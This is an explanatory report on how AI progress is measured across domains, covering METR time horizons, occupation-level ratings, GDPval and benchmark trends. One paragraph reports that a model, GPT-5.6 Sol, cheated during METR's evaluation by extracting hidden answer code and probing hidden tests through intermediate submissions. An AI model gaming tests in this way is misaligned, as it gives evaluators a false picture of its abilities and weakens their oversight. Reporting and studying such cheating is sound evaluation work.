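METR added its own suite of software and research tasks, most of which people had completed under timed conditions. It also added the Tesla data, which it handled separately.

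When many people fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty. METR therefore divided the human times on OSWorld by the human success rate of 72.36%, which turns a 60-second demonstration into 83 seconds. This is the expected total time people would spend if they tried the task one after another until someone succeeded. METR made similar corrections for the two mathematics benchmarks but not for its own suite, where people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lack of effort. It concedes that leaving these times uncorrected may make the software horizons too short in comparison.

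The next correction was for guessing. The formula becomes

chance of success = c + (1 − c) × σ( β × (log h − log t) )

where c is again the score from guessing. METR set it to 1/1000 for AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and to zero for other free-response questions. On a four-option test, a model facing a task exactly as long as its horizon succeeds 62.5% of the time, because it also guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions it can't answer.

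METR's method depended on how detailed the published scores were. Where it had scores for individual tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, it fitted h and β to them. A single overall percentage isn't enough to determine both, so where that was all it had, METR assumed that β was 0.6, as in its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the formula's average prediction equals the actual score.

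An invented benchmark with three free-response tasks, which take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes, shows how much the assumption can matter.

| Overall score | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 90% | 383 minutes | 144 minutes |
| Doublings between the two | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The two horizons are fairly close at a score of 70%, but at 90% one is more than two and a half times the other. If the true slope is 1.2 and a researcher assumes 0.6, progress will look about 60% faster than it is. METR's shortcut exaggerated growth on LiveCodeBench in this way, because the true slope there is much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut also gave faster growth than the full method on science questions and AIME problems, for other reasons. It worked better on METR's own suite, where its results were usually within 25% of the full method's. METR had only overall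 scores for OSWorld, so its estimate of growth there carries the same risk.

METR also excluded benchmarks on which longer tasks are barely harder, dropping a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length lowers a model's chance of success from 50% to only 44%. The horizon would have to grow 47-fold to raise the success rate on a given task from 50% to 80%, so a small error in the score would produce a large error in the horizon.

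For each benchmark that passed, METR kept only the models that set a new record and fitted a trend to their time horizons against release date.

### The gaps and rates in 2025

In science questions, mathematics and software, the best models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every 2 to 6 months. On METR's task suite, the horizon was around 100 minutes and doubled about every 4 months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Driving was the exception, with slower growth, but METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

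The gap between two domains can be converted into a lag:

lag = log₂(ratio of the horizons) × doubling time in the leading domain

With the factor of 50 and the four-month doubling time used earlier, the lag is about 23 months. The result depends more on the doubling time than on the factor. Changing the factor to 40 gives a lag of 21 months, and changing it to 100 gives 27 months. If the factor stays at 50, the lag is 11 months with a two-month doubling time and 34 months with a six-month doubling time.

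METR's software results provide a check on the 23-month lag. A fiftieth of 100 minutes is 2 minutes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in estimates that METR published in January 2026. Software models had therefore probably passed two minutes more than two years before METR's computer-use comparison of March 2025. This makes the lag slightly longer than 23 months, which is reasonable because software horizons grew more slowly before 2024.

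The lag stays constant only if the two doubling times are equal. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months in software and every 5 months in computer use, software gains 3 doublings in a year and computer use gains 2.4, so the lag grows by 2.4 months a year. METR's data are too noisy to rule out a difference of this size, so the lag could be growing slowly even though the two rates look similar.

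Some gaps between domains are wider than any that METR's cross-domain study measured. METR's later post on the limits of the method puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, around a sixtieth of its horizon for software. In the other direction, the study cites the suggestion that chess engines have horizons of years.

### Where longer tasks are not harder

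A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This relationship is weak for video. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That horizon of nearly 17 hours would have put video far ahead of software in 2025, but it would have been a poor measure of what the model could do.

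One possible reason is that video length is a poor measure of human time, since someone looking for a single scene can skip most of a film. METR therefore tested GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which includes labels for the parts of each video needed to answer the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. Longer software tasks usually do have more steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result.

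Pay, another natural unit for comparing sectors because every sector has wages, did no better on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with the price of the job. METR found this surprising because the work resembles that in other software benchmarks, and its later post does not explain it.

Office tasks may be another exception. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.27 for a tenfold increase in task length, which is only about 0.08 per doubling and would fail METR's test. METR recommends reporting plain success rates in such cases. Human working time then no longer serves as a common unit for those domains, which may include much ordinary work.

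### Whether computer use caught up

METR could not tell in 2025 whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, because it had so few of them. Bias in benchmark selection adds to the problem, and METR acknowledges this bias in its own suite. Like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years.

Later OSWorld scores give a partial answer. The best score rose from about 12% of tasks in the original 2024 paper to 66.3% in Stanford HAI's 2026 survey. In log-odds, that is a gain of 2.67, from −1.99 to 0.68. Dividing by METR's assumed slope of 0.6 gives about 4.4 doublings of the horizon if all the tasks are equally long. If task lengths vary, the average score rises more slowly as the horizon grows. With lengths spread as widely as in the invented benchmark above, the same gain takes about 5.3 doublings.

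The rise took at most about two years, so on these assumptions the computer-use horizon doubled at least once every 4.5 to 5.4 months. METR's software horizon has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. Computer use evidently kept improving, and there is no sign that it was catching up with software. However, this comparison depends on the assumed slope for computer use. With a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same scores imply about 6.7 doublings, or one every 3.6 months, close to the rate for software.

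OSWorld can't distinguish between long computer-use horizons because its tasks take people minutes and the best models already score almost as high as people. A model with a horizon of one hour and a model with a horizon of ten hours would both score near the top. To tell them apart, researchers would need computer tasks that take people hours, along with success rates for tasks of different lengths.

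### Software horizons in 2026

METR has continued to measure time horizons on software tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. These are some of the resulting estimates, plus one for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's March 2026 analysis.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
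| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | |

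For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days with the new suite, compared with 165 days with the old one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time shrank by about a fifth even though the domain, the method and most of the models stayed the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The choice of tasks alone could therefore explain a difference of that size between two domains, but it could hardly explain the much larger gap between mathematics contests and driving.

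METR's March 2026 analysis shows that the latest estimates have become sensitive to the choice of tasks. The suite has few tasks that the best models fail, and none longer than 30 hours. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of AI research tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, about a year apart, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months using the higher figure and every 4.2 months using the lower one.

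The logistic curve can also distort the estimated horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit these failures only with a flatter slope, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. METR also tried one slope for all models, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the other methods. This gives some support for a shared slope among models in software, but doesn't justify using the same slope for computer use.

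In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June, cheating complicated METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

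In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of skills relevant to AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two results show how well models perform on such tasks, but not how fast they are improving.

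### What errors in human times do to the rates

If every human time in a domain is twice as long as it should be, every horizon in that domain is also twice as long. This error doesn't change the domain's doubling time, but it does change its lag behind other domains. If the doubling time is four months, the lag shifts by four months.

Such errors are likely because an hour of human work means different things on different benchmarks. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the project, while the estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who already knows the code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical commentary, Naam estimates that a generally skilled programmer can take up to ten times as long as an expert in the particular field. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so it would shift a lag by about 13 months. That is more than half of METR's estimate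 of how far computer use lags behind software.

The times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. It had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The highest estimated times are probably too high, because an extreme value in noisy data is often extreme partly by chance. METR thinks correcting for the noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

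In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors affect the rates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Human time is therefore a better unit for rates than for levels, at least when the errors are similar for tasks of all lengths.

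Errors in the estimated task times affect the measured rates of improvement if they grow with the length of the task. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR assumes, a trend across the whole range loses one doubling, which raises its doubling time by only 8%. The year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 contains only 3.6 doublings, so losing one would raise the doubling time from 3.4 to 4.7 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks.

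Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost the same for tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, and rose in nearly a straight line outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

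The flat stretch makes it harder to compare domains at different levels. Software crossed much of it between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the rapid growth in those years may reflect a small improvement in ability. But growth did not slow afterwards, and the twelvefold rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 took place entirely above 30 minutes. Computer use was at about 2 minutes in early 2025, where the flat stretch begins for software. If computer tasks follow the same pattern, their horizon could have grown quickly for a while without much underlying progress. Fithian's curve comes only from software tasks, and other fields may have flat stretches elsewhere or none at all.

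### Horizons in a company's own research

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's own research tasks.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
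| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

The two rows are one doubling apart, so the rough slope was 0.69 in March, close to METR's 0.6, and 0.46 in October. Fitting METR's curve to the two rows gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, so the horizon doubled about every 5 months. Both horizons are far below METR's estimates of 12 hours and more for the best models, but the growth rate isn't much slower than METR's.

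The 80% horizon, by contrast, went from about 13 to 16 minutes on the same curves, a doubling time of around 19 months. This estimate is shaky because it extends the curves to tasks much shorter than those in the table. Naam also estimates about 16 minutes for October, after raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, and concludes that AI is improving far more slowly in real work than on benchmarks.

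His conclusion fits the 80% horizon better than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's agents became much more likely to complete long tasks, but the flatter slope suggests that they still failed a fair number of short ones. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its benchmark, so the difference may arise because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. It may also arise because researchers gave agents harder tasks as the models improved.

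Success rates vary widely even within this one kind of work at one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

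## Work judged acceptable by people in the occupation

OpenAI's success rates cover one kind of work at one company. Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech collected workers' ratings of AI answers across most of the US economy. The July 2026 version of their study covers 6,648 O\*NET tasks in 22 job families. It contains 60,845 ratings of answers by 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The team also compared newer and older models within each job family, which directly tests whether AI improves faster at some kinds of work than others.

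### How workers rated the answers

The researchers started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 (about 63%) that a language model could speed up by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of each task with all the information needed to do it, and five of the 41 models answered each example in up to 700 words. By July 2026 the team had ratings for a little over half of these tasks.

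The raters lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater checked that an example was realistic and typical of the job, then scored the five answers according to how a hypothetical manager would view them. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. Raters also estimated how long the task would take a person, and the median estimate was 2.75 hours.

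| Score | Meaning | Answers with this score or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | |
| 4 to 6 | Useful after editing | |
| 7 | Usable as it stands, meets the minimum | 60.0% |
| 8 | Usable, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

The study counts a score of 7 as a success, which is a modest threshold because an answer can reach it even if an average worker would have done better.

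### Success by job family

The table shows the families with the highest and lowest success rates and seven others. Slopes are per tenfold increase in task length, and a negative slope means models did slightly better on longer tasks.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Slope per tenfold | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | −0.06 | 0.19 |
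| Healthcare Support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours | −0.05 | 0.18 |
| Personal Care and Service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Office and Administrative Support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Business and Financial Operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Computer and Mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 0.29 | 0.06 |
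| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | −0.07 | 0.20 |

Repair probably scores high because the sample covers only a mechanic's written work, such as service records. A lawyer's job is mostly reading and writing, so the Legal sample includes much of what makes law difficult. Other families follow the same pattern, with construction at 68.4% and farming at 68.0%, but computing, where people already use AI heavily, at 55.6%. If the raters had judged whole jobs, the order would probably be nearly reversed.

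Task length explains little of the gap between repair and law. Legal tasks take about twice as long on average, but within an occupation a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by 0.17. Doubling the length therefore accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.81 gap.

Differences in standards between occupations may matter more. A lawyer may reject a contract clause over one loose phrase, while a mechanic may accept a clumsy service note as long as it is clear. Such differences make it hard to compare levels of AI performance between occupations. They matter less for comparing rates of improvement, provided people in each occupation judge old and new models by the same standards.

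### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways AI could improve. In a "crashing wave", models nearly always succeed on tasks below a certain length and nearly always fail on longer ones. As models improve, this threshold rises, and their success rate on the tasks it passes quickly jumps from near zero to near 100%. In a "rising tide", success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer, and better models raise them on short and long tasks alike.

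The slope distinguishes the two patterns. Using METR's data on software and research tasks, the MIT team estimated a slope of 1.08 per tenfold, or 0.33 per doubling, which is four times as steep as the 0.27 per tenfold in its own data. METR's own average of 0.6 per doubling is steeper still, at about 2.0 per tenfold. The MIT team's lower estimate may come from fitting one curve to models of very different ability, which tends to flatten it. For a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, the three slopes imply these chances of success:

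| Task length | Slope 0.27 per tenfold | Slope 1.08 per tenfold | Slope 2.0 per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 57% | 75% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 43% | 25% | 12% |
| 100 hours | 37% | 10% | 2% |

The team tested several explanations for the flat slope in their data. Their tasks don't include the very short ones in METR's suite, but removing those from METR's data only reduced its slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mixing models doesn't explain the flatness either, because the curves for individual models are about as flat.

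The remaining possible explanation is the tasks themselves. Unlike a long piece of software, a long report can still be usable with a weak paragraph, and many different versions may be acceptable. The study's design may also flatten the curve, because each example comes with all the information needed, while a worker might spend much of a 20-hour task gathering it. A model that answers in 700 words would then be doing a much shorter task than the worker's estimate suggests.

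The slope is significantly positive in 11 of the 22 job families, where it ranges from 0.14 to 0.39 per tenfold increase, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the other 11.

### How fast the success rate rose

The best models' success rate on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year, which means gains of 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year on tasks that take people between 5 minutes and 24 hours. At this pace, the success rate on a task would take nearly 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

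Mertens and colleagues estimate that if the trend continues, the best models will give usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow.

In an appendix, the team compared models from 2023–2024 with models from 2025, using only tasks that both groups had answered. The newer models' gains were about the same size in most job families, with a few exceptions that may reflect differences in how their tasks are structured. This is the best evidence so far that AI improves at similar rates across different kinds of office work, even where performance levels differ.

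The ratings are weaker evidence for any one small job family. Across all families, the 2025 models' success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than that of earlier models. Legal has only 600 ratings. If half of them are for older models, chance could shift its measured gain by roughly 8 points in either direction, so a measured gain of 9 points could reflect almost no improvement in law or nearly twice the average improvement. For Management, which has 6,510 ratings, the same margin is about 2.5 points.

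Careless rating can also make AI appear to improve more slowly in one occupation than in another. The team excluded raters who failed more than one of four attention checks. Ratings from those who passed every check showed a gain of 0.41 in log-odds a year across all models, compared with 0.34 for those who failed one.

Some of the gain comes from larger models rather than newer ones, and this part may be less even across sectors. Models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones by about 0.37 in log-odds on one-hour tasks, but by only about 0.19 on 100-hour tasks. Making models larger would then help most in occupations with short tasks. The gain from newer models was nearly the same at every task length.

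### Why doubling times can mislead

The same data imply a time horizon that doubles every 2.7 months. This doubling time and the gain of 8 to 10 percentage points a year describe the same improvement, although the doubling time sounds far faster.

To see why, write the log-odds of success as

log-odds = a + g × m − s × log₁₀(T)

where T is the task's length, m is the number of months since the start, g is the monthly gain, s is the slope per tenfold and a is a constant. Doubling T lowers the log-odds by s × log₁₀(2), or about 0.301 × s. The doubling time is how long the models need to make up this loss:

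doubling time = s × log₁₀(2) / g

For the best models, the slope s is 0.308 and g is 0.411/12, or about 0.034, which gives 2.7 months. Using 0.27 for s and 0.03 for g also gives 2.7 months. With g still at 0.03, a slope of 1.08 would give 10.8 months.

The next table keeps the monthly gain at the measured 0.034 and changes only the slope.

| Source of the slope | Slope per tenfold | Slope per doubling | Doubling time |
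|---|---|---|---|
| Office and Administrative Support | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.2 months |
| All job families, best models | 0.31 | 0.09 | 2.7 months |
| Personal Care and Service | 0.39 | 0.12 | 3.4 months |
| METR's data, as fitted by the MIT team | 1.08 | 0.33 | 9.5 months |
| METR's own average | 2.0 | 0.6 | 17.5 months |

Every row has the same yearly improvement in the odds of success, yet the doubling times differ by a factor of 14. When the slope is flat, success hardly depends on task length, so a small improvement extends to much longer tasks and the doubling time is short. In the MIT data, the length at which the best models succeed 60% of the time would grow from 1.5 hours to about 32 hours in a year, while their success on the original 1.5-hour tasks would rise only from 60% to 69%. If the slope is zero, as it may be for Legal and several other families, a doubling time has no meaning.

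Flat slopes also make the horizon depend heavily on the success rate chosen. In late 2025, the best models had an 80% horizon of less than five minutes on these tasks. Extending the same curve to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 hours, far longer than any task in the study.

Doubling times from different sectors are therefore comparable only if the slopes are similar. The broad agreement that Mertens and colleagues see between their doubling time of 2.7 months and METR's faster estimates is misleading, because METR's slope is much steeper. Combined with METR's doubling time of three to four months, that slope implies that the log-odds of success on software tasks rose by roughly 1.8 to 2.5 a year, four to six times as fast as in the MIT data. With the MIT team's estimate of METR's slope, the ratio is still between two and three and a half. The MIT team prefers to measure progress by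 the change in success rates on tasks of a fixed length, which is also the better way to compare sectors if the rates are converted to log-odds.

The effect of a stricter standard likewise depends on the measure. If only scores of 9 count, the doubling time falls from 2.7 to 1.6 months, and the team concludes that progress is even faster at higher quality. But the time needed to halve the failure rate rises from 2.2–2.8 years to 3.2–4.5 years, which suggests slower progress. The standard itself affects both measures. The slope of success against task length is flatter at the higher standard, which shortens the doubling time, and the failure rate falls more slowly when most answers still fail. On a task of median length, the 2025 models beat earlier ones by about 0.37 in log-odds at the standard of 7 and 0.44 at the standard of 9, so progress was only slightly faster at the stricter standard.

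### Comparison with a professional's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI's work with a professional's. It covers 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on real work they had done. A task might be to produce a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal brief, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours.

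The published results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A professional in the occupation ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by AI and one by another professional. Each comparison takes over an hour. As Epoch AI notes, the public leaderboard reports both the share of comparisons that the AI won and the share that it won or tied, so a score may rise from one report to the next only because the later report counts ties.

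GDPval assigns each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members, which produces some surprising groupings. OpenAI lists pharmacists and private detectives under retail trade, along with general managers and shop supervisors. The sectors are also broad enough that lawyers and software developers both come under professional services, so rapid progress in coding could hide slow progress in law.

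In 2025 the strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, but all models scored low in some other sectors. These results are rough. Retail trade, for example, has four occupations and therefore only 20 tasks in the subset, so the choice of tasks alone gives its score a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

Overall scores rose quickly. Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model they tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. A conference poster also titled *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best model by then won or tied roughly 74%. That figure isn't broken down by sector, so it doesn't show which sectors improved fastest between 2025 and 2026.

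The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 took about 15 months, almost the same period as the MIT study covered. It was about 1.5 in log-odds, or 1.2 a year, compared with 0.41 a year in the MIT data. AI thus improved about three times as fast on one set of office tasks as on another, a larger difference than the MIT team found between most job families. One likely reason is that GDPval often requires finished files, and newer models may have been catching up on skills, such as formatting documents, that the MIT study's short text answers hardly test.

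### How much the graders matter

The 2026 poster describes the same blind comparisons as the original paper, but does not make clear whether the same professionals graded the newer models. A change of graders could affect the results, because two human experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. An automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for them.

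Graders may also recognise AI work even when it is unlabelled. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. If professionals have since come to like or dislike these habits, scores could change without any change in quality. Scores also depend on the instructions a model receives. Telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully, among other things, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, more than the gap between o3 and GPT-5.

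Disagreement between raters would affect the MIT results as well. If the MIT raters also agreed only 71% of the time, and their errors were random, each verdict would be wrong about 18% of the time, and a true slope of 0.44 per tenfold increase would look like 0.27. This is not enough to explain the gap with METR, but it would cap the measured success rate at about 82% even for a perfect model, below the 88% to 97% forecast for 2030. The doubling time would hardly change, because random errors shrink the slope and the yearly gain by similar proportions.

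### What counts as good enough

The same work can score very differently under different standards. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. The experts rated about 26% of it bad and about 3% catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They considered 48% acceptable but weaker than the human's, and preferred the AI's version in the remaining 23% of cases. If these shares apply to all 61% of comparisons that GPT-5 did not win, about 82% of its work was usable, although only 39% had beaten the professional's.

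Whether usable work saves time depends on the cost of checking it. On average, the professionals needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's attempt. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person before review. If someone checks every attempt and redoes the ones that fall short, the average time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the win rate and H the time a person needs to do the task. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this makes the whole process only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Using GPT-4o, with its win rate of 12.5%, made the work slower.

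Trying AI first wastes time if its win rate is below about 28%. Above that, the savings grow steadily, and at 74%, with the same review time, the work would go about 1.8 times as fast. A steady rise in capability can therefore make AI worth using fairly suddenly, and this happens later in sectors where work is slow to check.

Both studies probably overestimate how well AI would do in an ordinary workplace, because their tasks come with the necessary context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what it needed to know. In sectors where most of the work is finding out what a client wants, AI could do worse than its scores on these tests suggest.

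### Cheaper tests of the same occupations

Expert grading is too expensive to repeat for every occupation and every new model. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried using language models instead. One model plays a worker and writes requests, another checks that they are realistic and answerable, and a third judges the answers against those of OpenAI's o3-mini. They estimate that 50 requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

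The cheap tests and GDPval rank models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across the occupations. The cheap tests are therefore useful for choosing a model for a particular job, but the correlation is little evidence of which occupations AI does best in. Every score is relative to o3-mini, so a model that beats it 70% of the time in both nursing and accounting could still be excellent at one and poor at the other. The correlation also doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

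Wan and colleagues also found that scores varied between models much more on some kinds of work than on others. They varied most on requests that involved advising or instructing people, and least on record-keeping and verification. If newer models barely outscore older ones at keeping medical records, a hospital's measured rate of AI improvement will be low. The models may have stopped improving at this work, or the requests may be too easy to show the improvement.

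### When every part must be right

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a spreadsheet benchmark from the company Surge AI, has a much stricter standard. Professionals in 13 domains wrote 70 questions about complete workbooks and data files, such as which tenancies will change rent in the next three years. Questions have about 11 criteria on average, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The best of 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median configuration passed 19.3%.

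An answer can be incomplete enough to fail even if everything in it is correct. On one question, GPT-6 Astra had to list the codes that identify housebound patients in a clinical data file. It gave three correct codes but missed five others. A worker in the MIT study might have called this useful with edits, but a hospital that used the list to find its housebound patients would miss many of them.

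This standard can make high accuracy look low. If a question has 11 criteria and a model meets each one independently 92% of the time, it meets all 11 about 40% of the time. At 86% per criterion, the pass rate would be about 19%. A gain of only 6 percentage points per criterion could therefore double the pass rate between the median model and the best one. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so the gain per criterion is probably larger, but strict scoring still magnifies small differences at this level.

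Requiring answers to meet every criterion can also create differences between domains. The finance questions average nearly 18 criteria each and the legal ones 6.5. A model that met 92% of criteria in both would pass about 23% of the finance questions and 58% of the legal ones, so it would appear far better at law. Garre and colleagues report no scores by domain, which is sensible because engineering has only two questions and real estate three.

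Progress can be fast even when scores are low. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, and in the two cases where the benchmark includes two versions of the same model, the newer one did better. Some of this improvement may come from the choice of questions, since each one started from work at which earlier models had failed. Those models were bound to score low, while newer models may have different weaknesses that the questions don't target.

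## Benchmark trends in software, security, finance, law, medicine and science

To measure how fast AI improves at a field's work, researchers need scores on the same tasks from models released at different times. The table below gives pairs of such scores for six fields, mostly taken from Stanford HAI.

For each finance and law test, Stanford HAI has only one set of results, from early 2026. Each set lists the 15 best models, some of which were several months or a year old. Any earlier model with a higher score would also be on the list, so the best score among the older models is roughly the record when that model came out. Stanford HAI gives only the year, 2024, for the first Cybench and MLE-bench scores, so the table uses the month each benchmark appeared. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and the CyberBench scores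 come from Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026).

| Field | Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (developer tasks) | 20%, February 2025 | 77.3%, February 2026 | 2.6 |
| Software | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (same tasks, some repaired) | 83.4%, May 2026 | 87.4%, September 2026 | 0.9 |
| Software | MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 17%, October 2024 | 64.4%, early 2026 | 1.6 |
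| Security | Cybench (hacking contests) | 15%, August 2024 | 93%, early 2026 | 2.9 |
| Security | CyberBench (finding and patching bugs) | 76.3%, June 2026 | 80.4%, November 2026 | 0.6 |
| Finance | TaxEval (tax questions) | 74.5%, November 2024 | 80.4%, September 2026 | 0.2 |
| Finance | MortgageTax (reading tax certificates) | 68.7%, February 2025 | 69.4%, February 2026 | 0.03 |
| Finance | CorpFin (reading credit agreements) | 63.1%, April 2025 | 68.3%, January 2026 | 0.3 |
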